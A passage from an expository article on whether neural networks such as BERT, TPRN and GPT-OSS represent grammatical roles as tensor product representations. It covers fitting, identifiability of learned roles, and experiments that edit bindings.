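McCoy and colleagues also tested four published networks that turn an English sentence into a single vector. For each task, they trained a classifier on a network's own vectors and counted how often it gave the same answer for the TPR approximations of those vectors. Averaged over three tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising paraphrases and rating similarity), agreement for the scheme that ignores word order was at most two percentage points below that for the best structured scheme in three of the networks. In the fourth, Skip-thought, the scheme that ignores word order had the highest agreement.

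They conclude that these vectors are mostly a "bag of words", a record of which words are present, with incomplete information about structure. This description fits less well on a fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. For two of the networks, tree positions gave 67% and 76% agreement, compared with 49% and 58% without order. Tree roles should suit both networks, since they process a sentence along a tree. But for the network with 76%, position from the left already gave 72%, so the tree added little beyond word order.

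Another test subtracted one sentence's vector from another's. If roles are positions from the left, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", since both differences leave only "now" in third place. If roles are positions from the right, "see" is second to last in one sentence and last in the other, so it does not cancel out. In all four networks, the equations that should hold for roles counted from both ends came closest to holding, and those that should hold if order is ignored were the furthest off. The vectors therefore do contain some information about word order, which ordinary test sentences did not reveal because the classifiers rarely needed it.

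### Trees in BERT

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) applied the method to all 12 layers of BERT. It approximated the vector at a special marker that begins every input and summarises the whole input. The table shows the average squared error for five of the layers, so lower is better. Errors can be compared within a row but not between rows, because vectors may vary more in some layers than in others.

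| Layer | From left | Both ends | Parse tree | Random tree | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.0034 | 0.0053 | 0.0037 | 0.0038 | 0.0039 |
| 7 | 0.0201 | 0.0226 | 0.0179 | 0.0237 | 0.0251 |
| 10 | 0.0428 | 0.0453 | 0.0363 | 0.0486 | 0.0507 |
| 12 | 0.0305 | 0.0334 | 0.0278 | 0.0340 | 0.0348 |

Positions in the parse tree fit best from layer 5 upwards, with errors 5% to 15% below those for position from the left. Random trees do clearly worse there, so the advantage comes from the actual grammar, not just from having many tree-shaped roles. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT implicitly uses a tree-like scheme. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of research on BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) caution that the differences are very small. Jawahar and colleagues also did not test whether BERT would behave the same with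 the approximated vectors.

The "both ends" column is another reason for caution. This scheme can reproduce "from left", so with enough training data it should do at least as well, but it does worse in all 12 layers, probably because it needs far more roles. Sentences of up to 30 words have 30 positions from the left but 465 combinations of left and right positions, many of them rare. The errors therefore partly measure how easy a scheme is to learn from the available sentences, and BERT may still use positions from both ends.

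Even a perfect fit to the parse tree would not mean that BERT has a subject role. These trees have no grammatical labels, and a word's role is only its path from the top. In "The spy helped the poet", the path to "spy" is left, right. In "The clever spy helped the poet", the path becomes left, right, right if the tree groups "clever spy" together, although "spy" is still the subject.

Other work found trees in BERT's vectors for individual words. As *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) explains, a fixed linear map $M$ can make distances between word vectors match distances in the parse tree:

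$$\lVert M t_i - M t_j \rVert^2 \approx d(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $t_i$ is the vector for the word $w_i$, and $d$ counts the steps between two words in a tree that links each word to the one it depends on. "Spy" and "poet" are each one step from "helped" and two steps from each other. Swapping them leaves these distances unchanged, so the distances determine the shape of the tree but not which noun is the subject. The direction of the difference between two vectors may encode the type of relation, which would identify the subject.

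BERT may also contain grammatical information that it rarely uses. Rogers and colleagues describe an experiment in which shuffling the words or removing subjects and objects did not change BERT's predictions. BERT's information about syntax may be incomplete, but they think it more likely that BERT doesn't need to rely on syntax for its tasks.

### Seven language models at the full stop

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the comparison to seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. These models read from left to right, so the vector at the full stop is the first that can contain information about the whole sentence. The researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, and counted only word-for-word reconstructions as correct. They then replaced the vector with a TPR approximation and tested the same decoder on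 that. They did this at five layers of each model, for three types of input.

For lists of three to five nouns, roles based on a noun's position from both ends of the list did about as well as the models' own vectors. Roles based on the preceding noun did substantially worse, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 positional roles. For simple sentences of the form "The spy helped the poet", the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect reconstructions. This does not show that grammatical roles are better than positional ones, because the template is fixed and positional roles would have done just as well.

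The third set was designed to separate grammar from position. It has adjectives, passives, relative clauses, pairs of clauses joined by "and", and clauses with "when", "before" or "after" at either end of the sentence. In the grammatical scheme, a word's role was its labelled path to the main verb, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". Adding an adjective to a subject doesn't change the subject's role in this scheme, but it does with the unlabelled paths in the BERT study. Roles based on position counted from both ends of the sentence still did substantially better than the grammatical paths.

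A decoder trained to write words in order might favour a code for word order, so the researchers trained new decoders to output a parse of the sentence, in two different formats, and gave them the same approximations. The approximation based on position from both ends still did best. They conclude that the full stop mainly encodes sequence. However, a decoder can derive the grammar from accurate word order, so this result doesn't rule out a weaker grammatical code alongside the positional one.

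The positional approximations often worked better than the vectors they approximated. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors but 96% from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a noisy positional structure, which the TPR reproduces without the noise. This is plausible, since the decoder was trained only on the model's own vectors and must have learned the structure from them. But the TPR is computed from the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the model's vector had partly lost. The 96% therefore shows that the decoder can read a positional code, but it doesn't measure how accurately the model stores that code.

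The finding also applies only to the vectors for full stops. When the researchers approximated GPT-OSS's vectors for all the words of a sentence it had to transform, grammatical roles fitted slightly better than positions. Experiments that edited those vectors also supported grammatical roles over positions. Grammar may therefore be easier to find in the vectors for individual words than in one that summarises the sentence, which could also explain why syntax trees are so easy to recover from BERT's word vectors.

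A network can also mix grammatical function and position. McCoy and colleagues allow for this when they test whether their method can predict a combination it has never seen, such as "doctor" as a subject. In varied sentences, "doctor" might appear where a subject usually does while having another function, and a partly positional code would then reveal the missing combination. For that experiment they returned to fixed templates, where excluding "doctor" as a subject also keeps it out of the subject's position.

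### The labels of built-in roles

None of these networks has built-in roles, so we can only infer that the same doubts apply to explicit-binding networks. But binding works as well with positions as with grammatical functions, and training reinforces whichever helps with the task. Explicit-binding networks can learn positional roles, as the captioning network did with its clusters for first and second words. The table shows which labels have held up when compared with the word itself or with its position.

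| Network and label | Same word with and without the role? | Position excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| TPRN: subject | no, "he" against "him" | no |
| TPRN: plural | no, "area" against "areas" | no |
| TPRN: determiner | no | no |
| TPRN: common noun | yes, "Doctor Who" | no, often follows an ordinal |
| TPRN: question phrase | yes, "who" | partly |
| Captioning network: parts of speech | no | no |
| TP-Transformer: numerator and denominator | yes, digits occur in both | yes, in a few examples |
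| Summariser: grammatical relations | no | no |

Numerators and denominators come out best because the clusters that Schlag and colleagues found swap correctly in nested fractions.

The entry "partly" for question phrases is based on a remark by Palangi and colleagues that TPRN correctly assigns role 1 to "who" in many cases where it is not the first word. They do not say how many, but they give a count for the corresponding symbol, which the network assigned in all 18 cases where "who" was the main question word but did not begin the sentence. The clearest check in their paper that the assignments do not just follow position therefore concerns a symbol, although the roles were supposed to represent structure.

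Later work can reuse a label without testing it. Moradshahi and colleagues call HUBERT's role vectors "presumably grammatical", citing the results for TPRN. A direct test would predict the role vectors from position alone, from the word alone and from both, then check whether adding grammatical function improves the prediction. Studies of attention in BERT have used a similar baseline. According to Rogers and colleagues, two studies found heads that attend to objects more than position would predict, but the studies disagree about subjects.

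TPRN's equations alone imply that its subject role cannot always distinguish subjects from objects. The labels describe the half of the layer that reads from left to right, where a word's role depends only on that word and the words before it. "Which poet helped the spy?" and "Which poet did the spy help?" begin with the same two words, so "poet" must receive the same role in both, even though it is the subject of the first and the object of the second. "The poet" also has the same role at the start of an active sentence as at the start of a passive one, so the role cannot reliably mark the person who acts. It could still mark subjects whenever the preceding words identify them, as they do for "the spy" after "Which poet did". The unlabelled half reads from right to left, so it reaches "poet" after the rest of the question and could give the word different roles in the two questions.

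## Whether the roles a network learns are unique

Even if the role that an analyst calls "subject" passes every comparison with word class and position, another set of roles, which the analyst would have labeled differently, might account for the same internal vectors. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if ideal data would leave only one possible value for it. Learned roles are identifiable if no other set of roles fits the network's representations equally well, apart from sets that only number the same roles differently.

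### Two readings of one matrix

The matrix for "dogs chase cats" is the sum of two bindings, but at least two pairs of bindings produce it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

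The left side uses the original roles, with dogs as the subject and cats as the object. On the right side, the first role still contains dogs, but the second contains (4, 3), the sum of dogs and cats. The new roles also work for "cats chase dogs", where the first contains cats and the second still contains (4, 3). A person could read them as "the one who chases" and "everyone involved". Both pairs of roles are linearly independent, so unbinding is exact with either. Finding the object with the second pair requires unbinding both roles and subtracting the first filler from the second.

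The main reason to prefer subject and object as the roles is that they need fewer fillers. With 100 nouns, the original roles share 100 filler vectors. The new roles need the same 100 vectors for the first role and up to 5,050 sums for the second, one for every pair of nouns. An analyst who allows each role to have its own fillers, or who looks at only one sentence, doesn't have this reason to prefer subject and object.

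### Recombining a list of roles

In an explicit-binding network, the analyst can look up which vectors the network bound. But a network with a list of roles also describes each role vector as a mixture of the roles on the list, and many lists can give the same vectors. In TPRN, the question-answering network that Palangi and colleagues built, the output for a word is $SBR^\top$, where $S$ contains the 100 symbols, $R$ the 20 roles and $B$ the attention to each symbol-role pair. Take any invertible matrices $P$ (100 × 100) and $Q$ (20 × 20), and make three changes:

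$$S \to SP^{-1}, \qquad B \to PBQ^\top, \qquad R \to RQ^{-1}$$

The new output is

$$SP^{-1}\,PBQ^\top\,(RQ^{-1})^\top = S\,(P^{-1}P)\,B\,(Q^{-1}Q)^\top R^\top = SBR^\top$$

so later layers receive exactly the same numbers. $P$ recombines the symbols and $Q$ recombines the roles.

For example, take a word with attention of 0.9 to role 9 and 0.3 to role 6. Replace these two roles with their sum and their difference:

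$$0.9\,r_9 + 0.3\,r_6 = 0.6\,(r_9 + r_6) + 0.3\,(r_9 - r_6)$$

The role vector is the same, but the word now mostly has the "sum" role. If role 9 marked determiners and role 6 marked subjects, neither new role would mark determiners or subjects.

Requiring each word to select exactly one role removes this freedom. If a word selects role $k$, its new attention vector is the $k$-th column of $Q$. This vector must also be one-hot, so the column must have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If every role is used, this applies to every column, and no two columns can be equal because $Q$ is invertible. $Q$ can then only reorder the roles. Role 9 might become role 4, but the same words would still share it. Discrete selection therefore gives the role numbers meaning. TPRN's training only encourages discrete selection, and the cut-offs that Palangi and colleagues used suggest that its roles are fairly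 soft.

The way TPRN computes attention also limits which alternative roles it could use. A word that has only role 6 would need attention of 0.5 to the sum and −0.5 to the difference, but a sigmoid never produces a negative number. Even when the required values are positive, a sigmoid may be unable to produce them. For example, no choice of weights inside a sigmoid will halve its output for every input. The original 20 roles are therefore special to the part of TPRN that assigns them, but not to later layers, which never receive the attention values.

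TPRN avoids the ambiguity between "object" and "everyone involved" because it never adds together the bindings of several words. A single outer product determines its two vectors except for their lengths and a shared change of sign. For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (1, −1) equals (2, 4) ⊗ (0.5, −0.5), but no role vector along a different line could give the same product. Each word's role vector in TPRN is therefore nearly unique, even if its description as a mixture of numbered roles is not. A network that stores several bindings in one sum, as Smolensky intended, does not have this advantage.

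### Entry-by-entry binding

The TP-Transformer, which solves mathematics problems, leaves much more freedom because it multiplies fillers and roles entry by entry. It binds (1, 2) and (3, 5) to get (3, 10), but (0.5, 1) and (6, 10) give the same result. In general, for any vector $d$ without zeros,

$$v \odot r = (d \odot v) \odot (r / d)$$

where the division is also entry by entry. An outer product of two 64-entry vectors leaves one number undetermined, while this product leaves 64. One can build a fixed $d$ into the network by multiplying the weights that produce the values and dividing the weights that produce the roles. The altered network behaves identically on every input, so no amount of data could show which version has the true roles.

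This matters for clustering, which depends on distances. Suppose three words have the roles (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The first is closer to the third, so *k*-means with two clusters groups those two. If $d$ multiplies the second entry of every role by 4 and divides the second entry of every filler by 4 to compensate, the roles become (1, 4), (3, 4) and (1, 8). The first is now closer to the second, so the clusters change even though the network's behaviour doesn't. The clusters for numerators and denominators that Schlag and colleagues found might therefore look cleaner or messier in another network that solves every problem the same way. A linear probe would be a safer test because it can compensate for the stretching.

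Entry-by-entry multiplication also gives the same result in either order, so you can't tell from the product which vector is the role. In the TP-Transformer, only their sources distinguish the two vectors. The filler comes from the positions that a head retrieves information from, and the role comes from the position that the head retrieves it for.

An analyst who fits a TPR to an ordinary network has a similar freedom. McCoy and colleagues apply a linear map to their TPR before comparing it with the network's vectors, and this map can stretch and rotate the whole space. They compare it to the choice between measuring height in metres and in feet. The map is reasonable for testing whether the network has role-filler structure, but it means the angles and distances between the fitted roles need not reflect anything in the network. A good fit also can't show which kind of binding the network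 uses, because all the major alternatives to the tensor product are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map.

### Learning the role scheme

Soulos and colleagues built a neural network, ROLE, to find the roles in an ordinary network without guessing a role scheme first. ROLE has a list of 50 role vectors and one filler vector per word. An LSTM reads the input and gives each word a mixture of the 50 roles. ROLE then binds each filler to its role, adds up the bindings and applies a linear map. Training adjusts all of these parts to bring the result as close as possible to the ordinary network's internal vector.

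They applied ROLE to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial task in which a command such as "jump opposite left" becomes the actions "turn left, turn left, jump". The network compresses each command into 100 numbers before producing the actions, and it gets 98.47% of new commands completely right. The table shows how often its output was still correct when ROLE's approximation replaced those 100 numbers.

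| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, mixtures | 94.83% |
| Learned, each mixture rounded to its largest role | 81.71% |
| Learned, rounded, then a new TPR trained on the rounded roles | 92.44% |
| Best hand-made scheme (neighbouring words) | 44.00% |

Retraining with the rounded roles recovers most of the drop to 81.71%, so most of the loss came from testing vectors under conditions they weren't trained for, rather than from losing information that only mixtures can carry. The rounded scheme is only 2.4 points less accurate than the mixtures, and by the argument about one-hot selection, it is also the one whose role numbers are meaningful.

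Soulos and colleagues then wrote an algorithm by hand that predicts which role each word receives. It has 47 conditions, uses 16 of the 50 roles and predicts every role correctly for 98.7% of the 20,910 commands. Here are the roles for two commands:

| Role | "jump around left after walk thrice" | "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | jump | run |
| 36 | around | left |
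| 8 | left | twice |
| 17 | after | opposite |
| 43 | – | after |
| 10 | – | jump |
| 4 | walk | right |
| 46 | thrice | thrice |

Several of these roles are easy to describe. In commands with "after", role 8 marks the last word before "after", and role 46 marks the last word of the whole command. Role 17 is harder to describe. It usually goes to "after" itself, but here it also goes to "opposite", and in a command that ends in "after jump around left" it goes to "jump". If that command ends in "around right" instead, "jump" has role 4, although the task treats left and right alike. Role 17 does occur in every command with "after" and in no others. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the network can use its presence to identify commands whose second part must be carried out first.

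They acknowledge that one can read each line of the algorithm but that the whole is "not intuitively transparent". They don't consider this a failure, because the algorithm has to describe what the network does, which need not be simple. The many roles based on position may even be efficient, because every command has a last word but not every command contains a direction or a number, and "twice" or "thrice" comes last whenever it is present. By comparison, a separate rule for every word in every context would take 151,688 conditions, and they estimate that describing the 100 numbers one by one would take at least 200 lines. The convoluted roles might also explain why networks like this one often fail on new kinds of commands.

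The comparison with 151,688 conditions shows only that the roles are simpler than a complete list of cases, and the figure of 200 lines is a guess. A bigger problem is that some of the complexity may come from ROLE itself. Its training penalises giving two words in a command the same role, which probably explains why "after" usually switches to role 43 when another word has role 17. ROLE also had 34 spare roles. If it had given one of these to "opposite", with the same vector as role 17, every approximation would have been unchanged and no penalty would have increased, but the analysts would have found two roles with fewer uses each. How readable the roles are therefore depends partly on which of several equally accurate schemes ROLE learned.

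### Why rich schemes fit so well

Splitting role 17 is a simple example of a richer role scheme reproducing a simpler one. Similarly, a scheme that counts positions from both ends can reproduce one that counts only from the left. This is possible whenever an item's role in the richer scheme determines its role in the simpler one, so a good fit doesn't show that the network represents the extra distinctions. In the extreme case, a scheme with a separate role for every word in every complete command could reproduce all the others.

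McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation. A successful approximation contains all the information the network uses, but it may also contain information the network lacks. They say one could remove parts of the approximation until its accuracy falls, but they leave this for later work because their aim was to show that some TPR fits. A first step would be to look for roles with nearly identical vectors. For lists of up to six letters, the scheme that counts positions from both ends has 21 roles. If the vectors for these roles fell into six groups by position from the left, the network would not need the position from the right.

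A model that can represent a simpler role scheme may not learn it in training. ROLE could ignore word order by giving every word the same role. Yet when Soulos and colleagues applied it to the sentence encoder Skip-thought, its error was about 5% higher than that of a TPR that ignores order. For another encoder, InferSent, ROLE's error was only about 7% lower than that TPR's. They conclude that ROLE provides little evidence of structure in these encoders.

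A TPR can fit even a network that doesn't combine roles with fillers. If each role and filler vector has a single 1 in a position of its own, each binding has a single 1 in its own cell of the grid. The linear map that follows can turn each cell into any vector, so it works as a lookup table of role-filler pairs. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial encoders. One was a real TPR, and the other had an unrelated random vector for each pair, such as "C in third place". Their method fitted both encoders well on the pairs used for fitting, but on pairs left out, it succeeded only for the real TPR.

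They applied the same test to trained networks, adding a penalty that encourages role and filler vectors to use fewer entries. In three large language models, accuracy on inputs with five unfamiliar pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. A TPR can therefore fit familiar pairs well and still be useless for new ones. With the penalty, the fitted TPRs predicted new pairs well above chance in almost all of the networks, the main exception being arithmetic in GPT-OSS. This is strong evidence that the networks combine roles and fillers systematically, but it doesn't show which roles they combine. "Subject and object" and "the one who chases and everyone involved" give the same matrix for every sentence, including sentences with new pairs, so the test can't distinguish them.

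### Whether data can settle the question

Researchers in computer vision have studied the closely related problem of learning *disentangled* representations. These have a separate part for each factor that varies in the data, such as an object's size or brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee that a network finds such a representation. The network's design also has to favour particular solutions, and those solutions have to be right for the data.

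Their proof covers any number of independent factors, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently, and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Now consider

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a model based on them can generate the same pictures equally often. But changing only the size changes both numbers. As in the TPRN example, this replaces two quantities with their sum and difference. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such replacements exist, even for distributions that a rotation would change.

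The theorem doesn't apply directly to networks like TPRN, which learn from correct answers and have an architecture that favours some roles over others. But the answers don't specify roles, so they can't distinguish between sets of roles that lead to the same answers. Which of those sets the network learns depends on the architecture, the training procedure and chance.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to measure how much disentanglement scores depend on chance. They used six learning methods with six settings each on seven sets of images, and trained every combination from 50 random starting points. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and the method and setting together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random start. In many cases, a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one, and they found no reliable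 way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. These models had no binding step, so the percentages may not apply to learned roles, but they show that interpreting one trained network as typical can be misleading.

A little labelling can make a large difference. In *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024) trained a network to represent pictures as approximate TPRs, with roles such as "floor colour" and "object shape". The role vectors are random and stay fixed during training. The network unbinds each role, replaces the result with the nearest filler from a learned list, and reconstructs the picture from the resulting TPR.

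Sun and colleagues note that this procedure makes the representation look like a TPR but doesn't ensure that the roles mean what they should. So they also train on pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, and label each pair with the role that changed, but not with its old or new value. The training rewards the network if the fillers of the two pictures differ most in that role. It also swaps those two fillers and checks that each picture turns into the other. If the pairs labelled "role 3" always differ in wall colour, role 3 has to represent wall colour.

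The network's disentanglement score, which measures from 0 to 1 how far each part of a representation reflects a single factor, averaged 0.86, 0.93 and 0.83 on three sets of images. The best competing methods scored 0.66, 0.96 and 0.48. The network's standard deviation across five random starts was at most 0.03, so its level of disentanglement was fairly reproducible. The labels alone can't explain its scores, because some competitors with the same kind of labels scored below 0.3 on two of the three sets.

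The same approach could work for grammar. "Dogs chase cats" and "dogs chase birds" differ only in the object, and a program could generate thousands of such pairs. But the researchers would then have chosen the categories, so a match between the roles and grammar would no longer show what the network learned by itself.

### Agreement between training runs

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether two strategies for explaining neural networks give unique explanations. The first finds a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour and then interprets it. The second starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places that could implement it. Neither gave a unique result. With the first, several parts could reproduce the same behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could fit the same network, and one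 algorithm could fit in several places. Explicit binding removes some of this uncertainty because the architecture determines where the role vectors are, but not what they mean.

Even if many sets of roles are possible in principle, training might reliably lead to the same one. Palangi and colleagues expected this but labelled the roles of only one network. Soulos and colleagues ran their experiment from three random starts and compared the accuracies but not the roles. Their results hint that the roles differed. With mixtures of roles, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between runs, but after the mixtures were rounded to discrete roles, the standard deviation was 7.28 points. Some runs therefore seem to have learned roles that were much closer to discrete than others.

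McCoy and colleagues provide better evidence of agreement between copies of a network, though only for roles that they supplied. They trained ten copies of a small network to reverse lists of letters, and a role scheme that counts positions from both ends gave at least 99.98% accuracy for every copy. In all, they tried four kinds of network on three tasks that depend on order, with ten copies of each, and the scheme's average accuracy was never below 97%. Position therefore matters in all the copies, but they might still differ in which positions they represent, because this scheme can reproduce simpler ones.

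A direct test for a network with a list of roles would be to train it twice, run both copies on the same sentences and find the pairing of role numbers that makes the copies agree most often. The pairing is necessary because the numbers are arbitrary. The copies agree if one gives determiners role 9 and the other gives them role 4, but not if the second uses one role for "the" and another for "a" and "an". An analyst could reasonably label all three roles "determiner", so comparing only the labels would hide this difference.

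For networks that compute a new role vector for every word, the researcher could fit a map from one copy's roles to the other's on half of the words and measure its error on the rest. For the TP-Transformer, the map must at least be able to rescale each entry separately. The comparison also needs a baseline that uses only the words themselves, because the two copies' roles for "the" could match without the copies sharing any structure.

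## Whether the network's output depends on the roles

Two copies of a network could have all the same roles and still not use any of them. Later layers may not use everything an earlier layer computes, so finding subjects and objects in a vector does not show that they affect the answer. Soulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks made mistakes even though their internal vectors contained the information they needed. A probe can also miss information that the network uses. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of digits. In some of these, a linear probe could not fully recover the digits from the internal vector, although the network produced the right output from that vector every time.

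Probing therefore can't settle what a network uses. Researchers have to change the internal vectors and see what happens to the output.

### Replacing a vector and editing it

One test, which substitution accuracy measures, replaces a network's whole vector with its TPR approximation.

The other test edits a single binding. In "dogs chase cats", with the vectors from the first section and birds = (0, 4), the edit subtracts dogs ⊗ subject and adds birds ⊗ subject:

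$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the matrix for "birds chase cats". A network that uses these bindings should now answer "birds" when asked who is chasing. An experimenter can also change a word's role by subtracting the word bound to its old role and adding the same word bound to a new one.

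In a real network the TPR is only an approximation. Let $h(x)$ be the network's vector for the input $x$ and $T(x)$ its approximation. An edit that should turn $x$ into $x'$ produces

$$h(x) - T(x) + T(x') = T(x') + \big[h(x) - T(x)\big]$$

The right-hand side shows that the edited vector is the replacement for the new input plus the part of the old input's vector that the TPR missed. If replacement works but editing fails, the missed part may contain a second record of the old structure that the network also uses. Editing is therefore the harder test, and it's closer to what someone would want to do with a role in practice.

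There was also a theoretical reason to try it. Soulos and colleagues recall that in the 1980s and 1990s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others argued that the parts of a mental representation must each have their own effects. Otherwise, the parts could not explain why thought is compositional.

### Swapping words in SCAN commands

Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit for the network that turns SCAN commands into actions, using the roles that ROLE had learned. For example, "jump opposite left" means "turn left, turn left, jump". Changing "opposite" to "around" should make the network repeat "turn left, jump" four times.

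This swap involves more than one binding. According to the algorithm that the researchers wrote to describe ROLE's choices, "opposite" has role 2 in this command and "left" has role 26. In "jump around left", "around" has role 3 and "left" has role 22, while "jump" has role 46 in both. When a swap changes the roles of other words, the researchers update those too, so the edit is

$$h' = h - W(\text{opposite}\otimes r_2) - W(\text{left}\otimes r_{26}) + W(\text{around}\otimes r_3) + W(\text{left}\otimes r_{22})$$

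where $W$ is the linear map from the TPR to the network's 100 numbers.

They also made several swaps in a row. Starting from "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", they replaced "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice" and "opposite" with "around". The output was correct after each swap. After the last one, the network produced the actions for "look right thrice after walk around right thrice", a command it had not received.

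Soulos and colleagues report that when they made random series of swaps, accuracy stayed above 83% however many swaps they made, compared with 98.5% for the unedited network. This is good evidence that the network uses the bindings separately, because a vector assembled from pieces of several commands would be unlikely to work if the network recognised only whole commands.

However, the edits do not test every role. The researchers exchanged only words of the same grammatical category and never replaced "and" or "after", because that would change too many other roles. So they did not test the most interesting hypothesis about this network, which is that it uses role 17 to recognise commands with "after". One could test this by editing role 17 and checking whether the order of the actions changes.

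### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues first made similar edits, with near-perfect accuracy, in small networks that manipulate lists of letters. They left out ordinary Transformers because each vector in them seemed to hold only one binding, so an edit would have overwritten the whole vector.

Edited full-stop vectors from large language models also worked almost as well as unedited ones. But this again depended on the researchers' own decoder, so the results show that the vectors have editable structure but not that the language models use it.

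Their experiments on GPT-OSS-20b fill this gap, because the model itself has to produce the answer. They gave it six tasks:

| Task | What GPT-OSS has to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | calculate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 |
| Syllogisms | pick the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises |
| Code | predict what a short Python program returns |
| Passives | turn an active sentence into a passive one |
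| Tense | turn a past-tense sentence into the present tense |
| Questions | turn a statement into a yes/no question |

The unmodified model gets 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passives right, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks.

For each task, the researchers fitted a separate TPR to each of the model's 25 layers. They then replaced the input's vectors at every layer with the TPR approximations, leaving only the fixed instructions unchanged, so GPT-OSS had to write its answer from the approximations. Replacing only one layer would have been a weaker test, because information could have reached the answer through the others.

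They compared five role schemes, which differ in what they assume each vector contains. Here is what each scheme puts in the vector for "helped" in "The spy helped the poet":

| Scheme | Contents of the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| No order | "the", "spy" and "helped", all with the same role |
| Position, own word only | "helped" in its position |
| Position, all words so far | "the", "spy" and "helped", each in its position |
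| Task, own word only | "helped" as verb |
| Task, all words so far | "the" as the subject's determiner, "spy" as subject noun and "helped" as verb, each as seen from the verb |

The phrase "as seen from the verb" means that a role combines the function of the stored word with the function of the word whose vector stores it, so the subject noun has one role inside the verb's vector and another inside the object's. McCoy and colleagues defined roles this way because one word can affect different words in different ways. For example, in "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" describes the poet but has little to do with the spy.

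The last scheme did best on all six tasks. With it, GPT-OSS's accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below normal, with the largest gap in arithmetic. It beat the "own word only" schemes, which suggests that each vector combines information about several words. It also beat the positional schemes, which suggests that the model organises that information by its function in the task. This second conclusion is less certain, because McCoy and colleagues describe the approximations based on the positions of all the words so far as reasonably strong too.

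The researchers' programs decided which word was the subject noun and which letter belonged to which variable, so the replacement vectors always reflected a correct analysis of the input. The experiment shows that GPT-OSS can answer from vectors organised in this way, but not how it produces such vectors or how it then calculates the answer. In arithmetic, for example, the TPR has a term for each number but none for the product of two numbers, so the model still has to work out the product from the replacement vectors.

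### Moving a word to another role

McCoy and colleagues then edited GPT-OSS's own vectors. In their introductory example, "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtract "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add it as an adjective of the object. This should make the model respond as if the sentence were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The examples shown with their results move the adjective from the object to the subject. For instance, "The economists stopped the polite tourists" becomes "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

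The table gives the accuracies that they highlight.

| Edit | Task | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a number | arithmetic | filler | 97.8% |
| Replace an element of a list | code | filler | 99% |
| Change the number of repetitions | code | filler | 100% |
| Change which function the program calls | code | filler | 95% |
| Change which variable the function receives | code | filler | 96% |
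| Swap two numbers | arithmetic | role | 97.8% |
| Move a letter to another list | code | role | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective | tense | role | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | tense | role | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | tense | role | 95.8% |

They tried 31 types of edit, with an average accuracy of 90.3%. If the ten in the table are among the 31, the others average about 87%, so the ten are somewhat better than typical.

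Moving a relative clause is especially informative because it tests whether GPT-OSS can apply a grammatical rule to the edited structure, rather than only copy the clause to a new place. In one example, a clause moves from a singular noun to a plural one, so the present-tense verb inside it has to change form. GPT-OSS usually applies the rule correctly.

McCoy and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the edits worked by changing the model's record of word order instead of its record of grammar. First, unlike the original Transformer, GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to its internal vectors, so there is no built-in position code for the edits to change. Second, in the passive and tense tasks, edits that followed the structure of the sentence were highly accurate, while edits that followed only the order of the words were not. TPRN's subject role lacks this kind of comparison.

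Each vector is supposed to describe all the words so far, so a full edit changes the vectors of many words. When the researchers changed only the vectors of the word in question, replacing a filler worked almost as well as with a full edit, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. The identity of a word is therefore mostly stored at that word, while its role is spread over the vectors of other words as well. Someone who reads or changes a role in one place may miss copies of it elsewhere.

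Edits can't show that a set of roles is unique. Take the alternative roles from the previous section, "the one who chases" and "everyone involved". The edit that puts birds in place of dogs as the subject is

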